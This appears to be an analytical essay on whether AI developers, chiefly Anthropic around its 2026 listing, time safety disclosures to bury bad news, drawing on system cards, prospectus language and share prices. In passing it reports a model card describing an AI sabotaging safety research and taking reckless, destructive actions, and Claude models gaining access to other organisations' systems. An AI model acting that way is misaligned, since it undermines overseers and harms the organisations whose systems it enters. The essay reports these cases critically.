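Outside critics often infer a motive from where a document appeared. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures before it had a model that needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused it of dropping part of that promise. Anthropic's main list of policy changes did not mention any such change.

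Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Obsolete later added that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the same page, did discuss the change. Anthropic had not withheld it, but readers could easily miss it. Judging whether "quietly" is fair would require checking whether Anthropic put flattering changes in the main list and awkward ones only in the marked-up copy.

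The accusation that Anthropic was hiding its third-quarter results was easier to settle, because Anthropic included them in an amended filing on 2 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That was 16 days before it set the share price, whereas a company hiding its results would be expected to keep them back until investors had bought the shares. The results showed an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before.

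The date, 2 November, was both the day before the US midterm elections and exactly a week after the first public filing. We can't tell from a single date which mattered.

### Could developers hide bad news by timing it?

deHaan and colleagues' three conditions for hiding news apply to AI developers unevenly. Date changes have to be common enough that nobody asks about them. Incident reports easily meet this condition, because they have no usual date. Flagship cards don't, since readers expect them on launch day and notice when one is missing.

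Timing also helps only if the developer can predict when attention will fall. A launch draws journalists and customers to anything published with it, so a developer could expect fewer readers a few weeks later. But people may also skip a 300-page card on launch day because they have a new model to try. Counts of card downloads in the days after each launch would help settle this. Developers have less control over when incidents become public, because victims, governments and reporters sometimes publish first.

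Finally, the news released at quiet times has to be worse than the news released at other times. The late cards so far don't clearly meet this condition. OpenAI rated deep research only medium risk, while Anthropic published the Fable 5 card, including all the setbacks it reported, on the day of release. But this comparison misses any results that developers never published.

### Danger as publicity

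Unlike a retailer, which gains nothing by drawing attention to a loss, an AI developer may gain something by announcing that its model is dangerous, because people may take the danger as a sign of power. The State of AI, a commentary site, argued that existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss and had helped it stand out from its competitors.

A developer that wanted publicity would place bad news differently. It would put a finding that its model could help build a weapon at the front, because the finding is frightening but also advertises what the model can do. It would put a failure of its own safeguards deep inside, because that only makes the company look careless. The Fable 5 card partly fits this pattern, with weapons on page 3 and sabotage of safety research on page 129, but Anthropic also put the model's reckless and destructive actions on page 4.

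Warnings can also harm the developer that issues them. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic's prospectus listed the company's own public statements about safety as a business risk, since they could lead to investigations or unfavourable treatment in government contracts. Zvi thought the company was trying to sound as much like a normal business as possible in the prospectus. Anthropic may be more willing to dwell on danger when addressing researchers than shareholders.

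### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and they closed their first day on the Nasdaq at $97.17, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). The press called it the first frontier AI company to go public. OpenAI may follow in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

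Some developers already belong to listed companies, including Google, Meta and, since SpaceX listed in June 2026, xAI. Developers with public shareholders are not obviously more likely to publish system cards late. Google had public shareholders when it published the cards for two flagship models late, but xAI had none when it published Grok 4's card late, and it published Grok 4.6's card on time after the listing. A single system card is also unlikely to move the share price of a company as large as Google's parent.

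Anthropic's managers now have a share price to think about, though perhaps not from week to week. Its seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so other shareholders can't vote them out after a bad month, and they have agreed not to sell most of their shares for up to a year. They sold about 23 million shares in the offering for $1.9 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. The company has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, so it may want a high share price in case it needs to raise more money.

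### What securities disclosure adds

Anthropic must now file 10-Qs, 10-Ks and 8-Ks. Investors can sue over misleading statements in these filings, so a false or incomplete account of an incident is more expensive there than in a blog post.

However, securities law protects investors, and what matters to them may differ from what matters to everyone else. If an incident cost Anthropic $100 million, that would be about 0.01% of the $1.1 trillion its outstanding shares were worth at the offer price, so the company could reasonably decide that investors don't need to know about it. The 8-K item on cyberattacks covers attacks on a company's own systems and data, so a Claude model breaking into someone else's systems would not by itself require a filing under that item.

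The risk of lawsuits also encourages a company to disclose bad news before it sells shares. Anthropic published the Philadelphia case 17 days before its first public filing and its account of the British test three days before. Both dates were Fridays, but neither suggests that Anthropic was holding back safety news until after the sale.

In the prospectus, Anthropic treated safety incidents mainly as threats to the business. It warned that a serious incident involving any company's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes one of the prospectus's real examples, from September 2025, when Anthropic found that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude Code tool against about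 30 targets. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company also cited the recent cybersecurity incidents.

Real examples matter because a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a possibility. When Anthropic warned that its models could gain access to other organisations' systems, they had already done so several times.

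In the filing, Anthropic also told investors that its models might advance faster than it could evaluate them. In a September draft, it called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). It also said it might discover some abilities only after a model was in use and had caused serious incidents. Companies have a legal incentive to list every danger they can think of, so this does not show that Anthropic skipped or rushed any particular test.

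### Is there any share-price evidence yet?

Anthropic's own shares provide no usable evidence. They fell by as much as 12% to $85.12 on Friday 20 November, their second day of trading (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Slide 12% as AI Stock Rout Spreads Across Global Markets*, 2026). But the Nasdaq index fell more than 4% that day and the chipmaker Nvidia more than 11% (Mediafax, *Acțiunile Anthropic, dezvoltatorul Claude, au scăzut cu 12% după debutul spectaculos*).

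Nobody yet knows how much such a new share moves with the market, so researchers can't calculate its abnormal return. About 8 percentage points of the fall are unexplained if Anthropic's shares normally move in line with the Nasdaq, but almost none are if they normally move three times as much. The following Tuesday they fell below the $83 offer price, and the cause was "not immediately clear", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026).

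Anthropic will not have a full year of trading data until late 2027. Researchers will also need a fair number of safety disclosures made while the shares are trading, but all the 2026 incident reports counted earlier came out before the listing.

Disclosure dates may become informative sooner than share prices. Researchers could adapt Segal and Segal's comparison of listed and unlisted companies by comparing Anthropic's disclosures before and after November 2026, with OpenAI as a control for as long as it stays private. If Anthropic's bad news moved to evenings and Fridays after the listing and OpenAI's did not, the share price would be a likely reason.
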